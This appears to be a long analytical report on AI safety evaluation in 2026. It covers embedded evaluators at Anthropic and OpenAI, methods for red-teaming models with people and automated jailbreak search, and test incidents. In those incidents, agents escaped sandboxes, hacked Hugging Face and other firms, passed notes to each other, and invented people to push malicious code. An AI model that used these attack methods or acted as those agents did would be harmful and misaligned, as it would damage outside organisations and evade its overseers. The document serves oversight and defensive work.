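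METR stands by its conclusions but says that its need for good relations with the companies affected the work. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to encourage comparisons between the companies.

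Leaving out a poorly supported claim is usually good practice, but an evaluator who depended less on the companies might have kept investigating until the evidence was strong, and might have told readers which company had the weakest monitoring. METR's admissions make these particular compromises easier to see, though readers can't tell how much difference the compromises made.

### Anthropic's three tiers

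In October 2026, Anthropic announced terms that gave METR more freedom. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators may challenge them in public. Evaluators in the highest tier have similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

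METR's six evaluators are in the highest tier. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can redact only narrow categories of information, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

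SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. After the review, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. "Anthropic's embedded evaluators" can therefore refer to people with very different rights, and a reader of one of their reports needs to know whether Anthropic had to approve the report.

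Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. The team can't share what it learns with anyone else at METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This should reduce leaks, but it also makes it harder for outside evaluators to apply what they learn at one developer to the next, which Apollo Research claims is one of their advantages.

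Anthropic compares the arrangement to financial regulators placing examiners inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for an authority with legal powers, and the bank can't choose a different one, but Anthropic selects its evaluators and sets the tiers. It also says evaluators should not depend on it financially, which is hard to reconcile with paying Accenture directly.

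Reuters reported in the same week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the negotiations said Anthropic had recently become more open.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, while OpenAI was still negotiating its own agreements, it dismissed three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

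The two explanations could both be true, because an employee could break a policy on sensitive information by the way he communicates with an evaluator. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, outsiders would need to know what information the employees handled, who received it and what the rules allowed. But even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, the dismissals could frighten other employees and make them less likely to mention problems that nobody thought to include in the agreed scope. Evaluators need to hear about those problems.

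### OpenAI's four agreements

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that in September, before the dismissals, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle was that assessors should allow time to fix problems before publishing.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. It also covers security, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Depending on the assessment, evaluators receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

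Apollo will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. It also has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI to test the company's monitoring.

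Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training and help correct faults. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he seems right. The work may be very useful to OpenAI, but it shouldn't count for much as independent scrutiny.

The published terms for Apollo and Transluce are detailed enough to compare with METR's at Anthropic. Apollo's terms come from its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo statements that Mowshowitz quotes, and from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Most of Transluce's terms come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mother Jones reports the limit on which researchers Transluce can speak to.

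| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, privileged legal material, model architecture | Information it can't technically provide, or that would endanger security or trade secrets | Anything beyond the agreed access; Transluce can ask for more |
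| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Employees OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
| Control over the report | No veto; narrow redactions | Redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions of non-public information; no public results on internal-only models |
| What evaluators can say about limits | They can publicly dispute redactions | They can explain how redactions affect their conclusions | They can list refused requests and explain the effect on their conclusions |

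Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, an engineer might tell an evaluator that someone switched off a monitor for a week. The engineer may be mistaken, so requiring confirmation is reasonable. But if OpenAI declines to confirm the claim and the logs are outside the agreed scope, Apollo can only tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

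The restriction on what Transluce can publish about internal-only models is more serious, because one of the main arguments for embedding evaluators is that models can be dangerous before release. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model, but the public will see results only for models that OpenAI has released. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them. Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee.

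### Altman's pledge of "employee-like access"

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and calls the four organisations good choices, but says the terms don't fulfil that promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord, also signed in September, and Mowshowitz thinks they may well meet those commitments. He worries that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's stronger pledge, which its announcement didn't mention, and hopes the pilots will lead to fuller access.

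Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. This is better evidence than a critic's opinion, since Transluce knows the terms of its access and has reason to keep a good relationship with OpenAI. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed.

Other critics focus on contact with staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can point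 out what evaluators have missed.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. OpenAI hasn't yet provided the level of access Altman promised, though its points are reasonable for a pilot, and a company might sensibly begin with a few models and a small team.

### What evaluators with inside access have published

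The clearest published result comes from the pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system, which METR and Redwood carried out between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher. According to Reuters, the researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site and didn't let its devices leave the building. They found several new vulnerabilities, including the one that could have concealed agents' actions.

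Two people found serious faults in three weeks, which is good evidence that inside access can be productive. The public learned much less than OpenAI, which received a 61-page report. The evaluators published a broad summary in October, about ten weeks after they finished. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no right to disclose it on their own. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

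SecureBio has published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. In November, METR published an analysis of the pace of Anthropic's research, based on internal data and staff interviews. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its main finding was that development was around twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the METR project was separate from the embedded evaluator programme and had started well before it. He said METR had reached its conclusions independently, but acknowledged that Anthropic had "redacted a lot", which made METR's work harder to check. In his view, the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could have helped other developers move faster.

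Apollo plans two reports on its work at OpenAI, one on what the training rewards and another on evaluations, internal use and whether anyone would detect subversion. Each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

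## Finding failures: experts, crowds and automated attacks

An evaluator inside a company can search its logs for failures that have already happened. To find other failures, testers have to cause them. They can use subject experts, general testers, paid crowds, open competitions or software that searches for attacks. Large developers usually combine several of these methods.

### Four ways to use people

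Subject experts understand the harm but may know little about AI. For the email assistant, a red team could pair a crisis counsellor with one of its own testers. The counsellor decides what a frightened user would write next and whether the assistant's draft would make things worse. The tester runs the software and tries to get around its refusals. They might finish only six conversations in a day, far too few to test many inputs, but the counsellor could notice harm in those drafts that another tester would miss.

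General testers know how AI products go wrong, and they can move between the model and the software around it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* describes an operation in which Microsoft's testers used a prompt injection in a language with little training data to discover an AI product's internal functions. They then used a second injection to make the product write a script that ran those functions and gave them private user data. They wrote both injections by hand. A tool that only checked the model for forbidden answers would probably have missed this, because the harm came from combining several small weaknesses.

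In paid crowd testing, an organiser recruits people online, gives each a short task and has other people or a model label the conversations. Anthropic's early exercise, which Ganguli and colleagues described in 2022, collected 38,961 attacks. That total is a better measure of effort than of how many different faults were found, since a thousand attacks can expose the same fault. A crowd adds variety, but people in short sessions will mostly find failures that are easy to cause.

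In an open competition, the organiser publishes a target and a rule for success, and anyone can enter. A few entrants may produce all the important results. Competitions suit narrow goals that software can check, such as getting an agent to send a particular message. They are impractical for questions like whether a reply would hurt a grieving person, because specialists would have to judge thousands of entries.

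### How automated search works

Automated search is a loop. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, divide it into four steps, which they call propose, score, select and update. For the email assistant, the loop could work like this:

1. A program writes an email containing a hidden instruction to forward a private test message.
2. It delivers the email to a test inbox and asks the assistant for a summary.
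3. A grader checks whether the message left the account. If it didn't, the grader gives partial credit for progress, for example if the assistant opened the private message before stopping.
4. The program keeps the most promising emails, changes them and starts again.

Partial credit matters because a grader that reports only success or failure can't show the program which failed attempts came closer to working. In Nasr and colleagues' search, one language model wrote new attempts and another scored them from 1 to 10. A database kept a varied selection of the best so that the search wouldn't spend all its time on one idea. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

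The researchers also retrained the attacking model with reinforcement learning. In each of many sessions, the model got five tries at a target and received the response and score after each try. The researchers then adjusted its weights to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

Both methods can work with only the target's outputs, but gradient-based attacks normally require access to the model's weights. A gradient shows how a small change to the input would change the probability of a chosen output, so the program can calculate which words to replace instead of guessing. These attacks are also slow. According to Nasr and colleagues, one well-known method takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to improve a string of only 20 tokens (words or parts of words). They generally recommend methods that work on ordinary text instead.

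An automated search finds whatever the grader rewards, which may not be a real failure. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the attacking model scored well by repeating a string many times, which worked because language models tend to echo repeated text and showed almost nothing about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand, and any team that uses automated search needs time to do the same.

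Microsoft's red team automates parts of its work with PyRIT, a free toolkit it develops and publishes. PyRIT contains sets of prompts, converters that rewrite a prompt in another form, ready-made attack strategies and graders for several kinds of output. A tester supplies the goal and combines the parts. The tool can vary a prompt a person wrote, or use a model without safety training to attack the target. It can also repeat an attack many times to estimate how often the attack succeeds. The team says it used PyRIT to move from fully manual testing to manual testing with automated support, but it doesn't say how many more faults it found as a result.

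### What it took to break Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on the effort that went into testing its classifiers and on the results. These models monitor conversations and block those that seem to involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers looked mainly for universal jailbreaks.

In the first test in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people attacked a prototype over two months for a prize of up to $15,000. No one found a single method that produced detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical version and tested it with 10,000 software-generated jailbreak prompts. These succeeded 86 per cent of the time against the unprotected model and 4.4 per cent of the time against the protected one.

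The four winners of the public contest in February 2025 succeeded on its sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 4.4 per cent figure is good evidence that the classifiers stopped most ready-made attacks, but it couldn't show whether somebody would get past them within a week. But contestants had two advantages over a real criminal. An automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout.

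*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on four more systems. The paper counts an attack as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. In the table, "universal" means an attack worked on every question.

| Classifiers tested | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
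| Public contest, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak and one borderline case |
| Older design, tested again | 695,000 queries | 13 high-risk attacks, 4 of them universal, which took 27 hours on average |
| Single classifier that reads requests and answers together | 226,000 queries | 2 high-risk attacks, one of them universal, which took 100 hours |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 queries | 5 high-risk attacks, none universal |
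| Version for everyday use | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | 1 high-risk attack, which took 30 hours; none universal |

The classifiers probably improved, but the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about four high-risk attacks. If such attacks turn up at random, testers would still find one or none about 12 per cent of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the bounty between some tests.

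These figures also don't clearly separate human from automated testing. In the last test, people made about 114 attempts an hour. Few could write that many prompts and read the answers, so some were probably using scripts.

According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, omits this. The bounty hunters made 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, and someone who knew only that result would not have known that others had succeeded.

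### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, stated that they had found one in every system they had tested. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first took an expert 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, while the second took over seven hours and required a new attack.

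This fortyfold increase comes from tests of two systems and concerns the kind of harm that companies defend against most heavily. The institute describes progress as uneven, and found that the safeguards' strength depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into them. More capable models weren't noticeably harder to break. *State of Jailbreaks*, by the head of the institute's red team (Davies, 2025), reports that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. It also reports that models with public weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

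The most recent figure for a named model is from spring 2026. AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step agent tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

These times are for some of the world's most experienced attackers. The institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. But a novice who can copy a finished attack may need only a few minutes, as the 10-minute case suggests.

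### Microsoft's case for simple attacks

Microsoft's red team has found that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. It recommends trying the basic ones first, because real attackers are more likely to use them. In one case, a model that accepts both text and images usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal, but often complied when testers put the instructions in a picture. The team also cites a study of 100 web pages that may have fooled a phishing detector. The attackers relied on simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo.

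The team doesn't count how often each kind of attack worked, but its advice makes sense for most products. Few commercial systems give outsiders the internal values that a gradient-based attack requires. Testers who spend their budget calculating one perfect input may also miss that the product follows instructions in a picture.

### The tests in *The Attacker Moves Second*

Nasr and colleagues start from the computer security principle that a defence has to withstand someone who knows how it works and designs an attack against it. They object that researchers usually test defences for language models with a fixed list of old attacks, or with a general-purpose attack program given little computing power. Their paper is academic in method and purpose, but most of the main authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

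They tested 12 published defences, using the attack they thought most likely to beat each one. Attack success rates had originally been reported as near zero for most of the defences, but in these tests most failed more than 90 per cent of the time. The table gives one example of each type of defence.

| Type of defence | Example | Fixed attacks succeeded | Adaptive attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
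| Marking which text the model should trust | Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| A separate filter | PIGuard, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
| A second run that checks for hijacked actions | MELON, with Llama 3.3 70B | 23% | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

The two figures for MELON show how much an attacker can gain from knowing the defence's design. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions both times. The search often got past this check by luck. When given details of the defence, it found instructions that took effect only during the real task.

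An attack success rate of 95 per cent means that the search eventually found a working attack in 95 per cent of the scenarios, possibly after many tries. Adding Spotlighting as a defence cut the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75 per cent to 47 per cent, though Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise the success rate against that model. They accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers, but they object to calling a defence robust just because old attacks no longer work on it.

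They also held an online competition with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote text that an AI agent would come across, for example in a workplace messaging app, while doing a task for someone else. They could see the agent's reasoning and actions, and software usually decided whether they had tricked it. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, and the shortest on each challenge won $200. The organisers wanted to encourage new ideas, but this rule also rewards people for trimming an attack that already works, so the number of successful entries will overstate the number of different weaknesses.

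At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. This comparison favours the humans because it sets one run of the search against up to several hundred people. Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search. The result is therefore strong evidence that a crowd with some skilled members can find failures that one automated run misses, but weak evidence that a typical red teamer would beat the search.

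The success rate per entry was much lower, ranging from almost zero to 44 per cent depending on the defence and the model. Someone could therefore describe the competition as either a total defeat for the defences or a fairly good result for some of them.

### Likely attackers and determined ones

Microsoft's team and Nasr and colleagues disagree less about technique than they seem to. Microsoft's complaint is about gradient-based attacks, which Nasr and colleagues also found unreliable and used on only one of the 12 defences. Both groups think people are still very good at breaking models.

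Nasr and colleagues differ from Microsoft on how hard a tester should try because the two have different aims. Microsoft's advice helps a company find out what attackers are likely to do to its product. Nasr and colleagues want to know what a determined attacker could do, so they assume plenty of computing power and say they aren't measuring how hard a defence is to break.

The owner of an email assistant needs to know how it withstands both simple attacks and longer attacks by specialists. A criminal who hopes to make $500 from a mass mailing won't pay a specialist to work for 40 hours, so a few days of simple attacks will show most of what that criminal might try. A rival company that wants to read a merger negotiator's mail might pay for those 40 hours. If the red team has tried only simple attacks, the owner can say the assistant resists common attacks, but shouldn't tell the negotiator's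 firm that it is secure.

Microsoft's team also says that attackers use simple methods because most models have been easy to jailbreak. If so, attackers may change their methods as defences improve. AISI's experts already had to invent a new attack to break the better defended of the two systems they tested. Once someone publishes an attack that took a specialist a week to develop, everyone else can use it easily. A company that tests only for likely attacks therefore has to repeat the test whenever a new method spreads.

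### What automation changed in 2026

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes UK AISI's red team testing an unnamed AI system. The system refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, but gave detailed instructions after the team used its own algorithm to send it thousands of prompts. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

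Developers have expanded their own searches for failures. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which is like running a thousand of Nvidia's A100 chips for about a month. Few university groups could afford anything similar. OpenAI also used human experts and outside testers, and said it would continue the automated red teaming after release.

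Outside experts still seem to have been needed, even with all that computing. According to a blog post by Penligent, a security vendor, the same system card says AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. If this second-hand account is right, specialists with a few hours could still find attacks that OpenAI's much larger search had missed or its fixes hadn't covered.

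The strongest attacker in 2026 is probably an expert with good software. The expert chooses a promising type of attack, and the software tries thousands of versions of it. In a study published in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues ran a search that tried many strategies without human guidance, but they didn't notice a completely new one. Better attacking models may have narrowed the gap with humans since then.

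Experts are also still needed to judge results. Microsoft's team finds that a language model can reliably spot hate speech or explicit sexual content, but is less reliable in medicine, computer security and weapons science. If the grader can't tell a working procedure from a confident but wrong one, the automated search will drift towards wrong answers. Language and culture cause similar problems. Microsoft did the safety training for its Phi-3.5 models only in English, and the team found that it carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The team doesn't know how far this holds for languages with less training data, and people from another culture may have different ideas about what counts as harmful.

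### Dividing a fixed number of hours

A sensible rule is to use each method only for failures that a cheaper one can't find, and to reserve about a third of the hours for whichever methods are still finding new faults near the end. Suppose the email assistant's owner buys 360 hours of testing, spread over ten days. The figures below are a starting point based on judgment, since no published study seems to have compared different ways of dividing the hours.

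| Use of the time | Hours |
|---|---|
| General testers try simple attacks on everything in the scope | 72 |
| Specialists test and judge conversations with users in trouble | 54 |
| Skilled attackers study the filters and approval screen, then design attacks against them | 72 |
| Testers set up automated search and check its results | 54 |
| Held back for the last three days | 108 |

The automated search should start on the first day, because it can run overnight and takes little staff time once it works. A paid crowd or a competition would need a separate budget and more preparation. Either makes more sense for a product that is already public, or for a filter that the company can test without revealing the rest of the product.

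On the seventh evening, the team decides how to use the remaining 108 hours. Suppose the general testers have found nine faults, but only one in their last 20 hours, and it was minor. The skilled attackers have found three, including two serious ones in their last 20 hours. The skilled attackers should get most of the remaining time because they are still finding serious faults, even though the general testers have been more productive on average. Some time should also go to repeating successful attacks after the engineers have made their fixes.

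Several signs suggest that a team has divided its time badly:

- It reports 40 successful attacks, and one fix would stop them all. These are 40 variants of one failure, and the team should have moved on after the first few.
- Nearly all the failures happen in the first reply, in English. Nobody has spent enough time on long conversations or the product's other languages.
- The automated search reports hundreds of successes that nobody has read.
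- Specialists spent their hours learning to jailbreak the model, while general testers judged the medical answers.
- Every attack on the filter came from an old list, and nobody read how the filter works before trying to get past it.
- The team found all its serious faults in the last two days. It was probably still learning how the product works when the money ran out, and more time would probably have turned up more faults.

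## Preventing tests of AI agents from doing harm

When a red team tests a chatbot, a failure usually stays in the transcript. If the system can also browse the web, run code and log in to accounts, a failure can affect people outside the test. Suppose the email assistant's testers invent a company for their fake inbox, and a real company has the same name. If the assistant forwards private mail to that company, a stranger may receive a real email.

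Developers run some agent tests many thousands of times, so even rare behaviour turns up. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of 10,000, a team that does 50 runs will probably never see it, but a developer that does 140,000 should expect to see it about 14 times. When testers measure what a model can do, they deliberately increase the risk by switching off the filters that protect the public and setting difficult tasks that reward persistence.

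In 2026, five organisations acknowledged that agents had acted against outsiders during cybersecurity tests. Three of the five had used the same contractor, Irregular, a Tel Aviv firm that builds and runs such tests.

| Developer or tester | Who ran the test | Intended containment | What failed | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Sealed environments, with an internal service for software packages | Agents broke out through the package service | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |
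| Anthropic | Anthropic and Irregular | An environment without internet access | The connection was open by mistake | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July; it found another case in August |
| Google | Irregular | A task about a fictional company | The agent had internet access by mistake | Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July |
| Meta | Irregular, for Meta | An environment without internet access | The connection was open by mistake | As for Google |
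| AISI | AISI | Isolation from AISI's own systems, but with the internet open | Nothing limited what agents did online | AISI's security team, on 28 July |

### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI tested an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on the ExploitGym benchmark to see how well they could find and exploit security flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Agents could get software packages from a service inside OpenAI's network, and they found previously unknown flaws in that service that let them reach the internet. They also used the service to leave each other notes. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions to the benchmark.

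OpenAI had several chances to prevent this, as the timeline in OpenAI's technical report makes clear:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.
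- On 5 July, after the package service crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and blocked the flaws they knew about.
- On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

Hugging Face detected the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face went to the police before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face's public notice and at first contacted Hugging Face only as a worried customer. On 19 July, a separate alert led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

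The tasks contributed to the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Many agents already had the answer they needed, but they had read about the public version of the benchmark and concluded that its grader would require more. OpenAI's grader didn't, so much of the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

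### The open connection in Irregular's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to break-ins at three organisations. The prompts had said that the test was a simulation without internet access, but the models had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

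In the most damaging case, the fictional target shared a name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran within about an hour. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company, then stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic told the three organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything.

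Anthropic first described these events as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It withdrew that judgment in September, after altering the evidence in the transcripts and rerunning the models from various points. Mythos 5 had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, but making them look more real barely changed its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, as well as the open connection. It also concedes that it shouldn't have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. The research model's decision to stop is also less reassuring, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

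While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, which the first review had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried it out in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Much less is public about Meta and Google. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 entered another company's systems and changed them. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for Irregular, who called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

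During a cybersecurity firm's test in May, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies, one of which had the same name as the test's fictional target, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. The public found out only in September, from the *Wall Street Journal*. Google said that Gemini had stopped in all three cases and that the companies had been informed. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for an announcement because, it said, its safety checks had worked as intended. That is a weak reason, because Gemini stopped only after it had entered all three companies' systems.

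Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) also lists OpenAI among the developers with incidents linked to Irregular, but the attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own environment.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI opened the connection deliberately, because the agents needed to download tools and it wanted them to have what a capable human attacker would have. It was comparing two cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. The isolation from AISI's own systems held, and no agent tried to break it.

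In ten of the runs, however, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst of these, described in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The behaviour began on 25 July and continued until the morning of 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert.

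Agents went out of bounds in 10 of the 122 runs (8 per cent), but the rate differed widely between models. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs and Mythos 5 in nine of its 43 (21 per cent). These nine runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. They may therefore reflect fewer than nine separate decisions to go out of bounds.

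Anthropic stopped its own cyber evaluations on 23 July, two days before AISI's trouble began, and published its reasons on 30 July. If Anthropic had immediately warned everyone testing the same models, even before it knew the details, AISI might have reconsidered the open connection.

### METR's stolen key

A test can also cause harm if somebody steals the testers' access. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen an API key in March. An API key is a credential that lets software use a developer's models. A researcher had been running agents on a personal cloud server behind a login page, but a fault in the server's AI-written software silently turned the login off. Over three weeks, the attackers used about $600,000 worth of credits.

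METR didn't notice because its legitimate work looks much the same. Its evaluations use huge amounts of model output and produce many odd error messages, most of them harmless. The developer had donated the credits, so METR received no bill, and METR couldn't set a spending limit on the key.

The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes that the attackers saw nothing sensitive. A key to a model with its safeguards off would have been far more dangerous. Only a month before the theft, METR (2026) had described its controls, which included approved devices, layered logins and limits on which transcripts each researcher could see. These controls did little to protect a key stored on a personal server. METR has since tightened its rules on where staff can put credentials and added spending alerts where it can.

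METR says an initial scan of its own evaluations has found no sign of agents hacking outsiders.

### Contractors, divided responsibility and haste

A developer that hires a popular testing firm benefits from the firm's experience, but is also exposed to the same faults as the firm's other clients. At Anthropic, the fault was harder to see because the work was divided. Irregular built the environment, Anthropic wrote the prompt, and each seems to have relied on the other to make sure that the two matched. Anthropic accepts that both companies could have checked the connection beforehand or read the logs more carefully.

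Doing the work in-house wouldn't solve this, because the problem also arose at OpenAI and AISI, where no contractor was at fault. At OpenAI, the split was internal. The leaders who dealt with the crash on 5 July didn't understand the significance of the message board, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats this mainly as a failure to act on warnings, and the alert of 27 June supports that reading.

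There is less evidence that haste contributed to these incidents. OpenAI restarted its evaluations two days after learning that agents had taken over an internal service, which looks hasty in hindsight, though it had fixed the faults it knew about. AISI's mistake was more a matter of habit than haste. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to revisit that judgment as models improved. Nobody seems to have traced any of these incidents to a launch deadline.

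Anthropic hurried its first report, which was wrong about the models and missed a case. But the affected companies needed to hear quickly, and they could wait for an explanation of Claude's reasoning.

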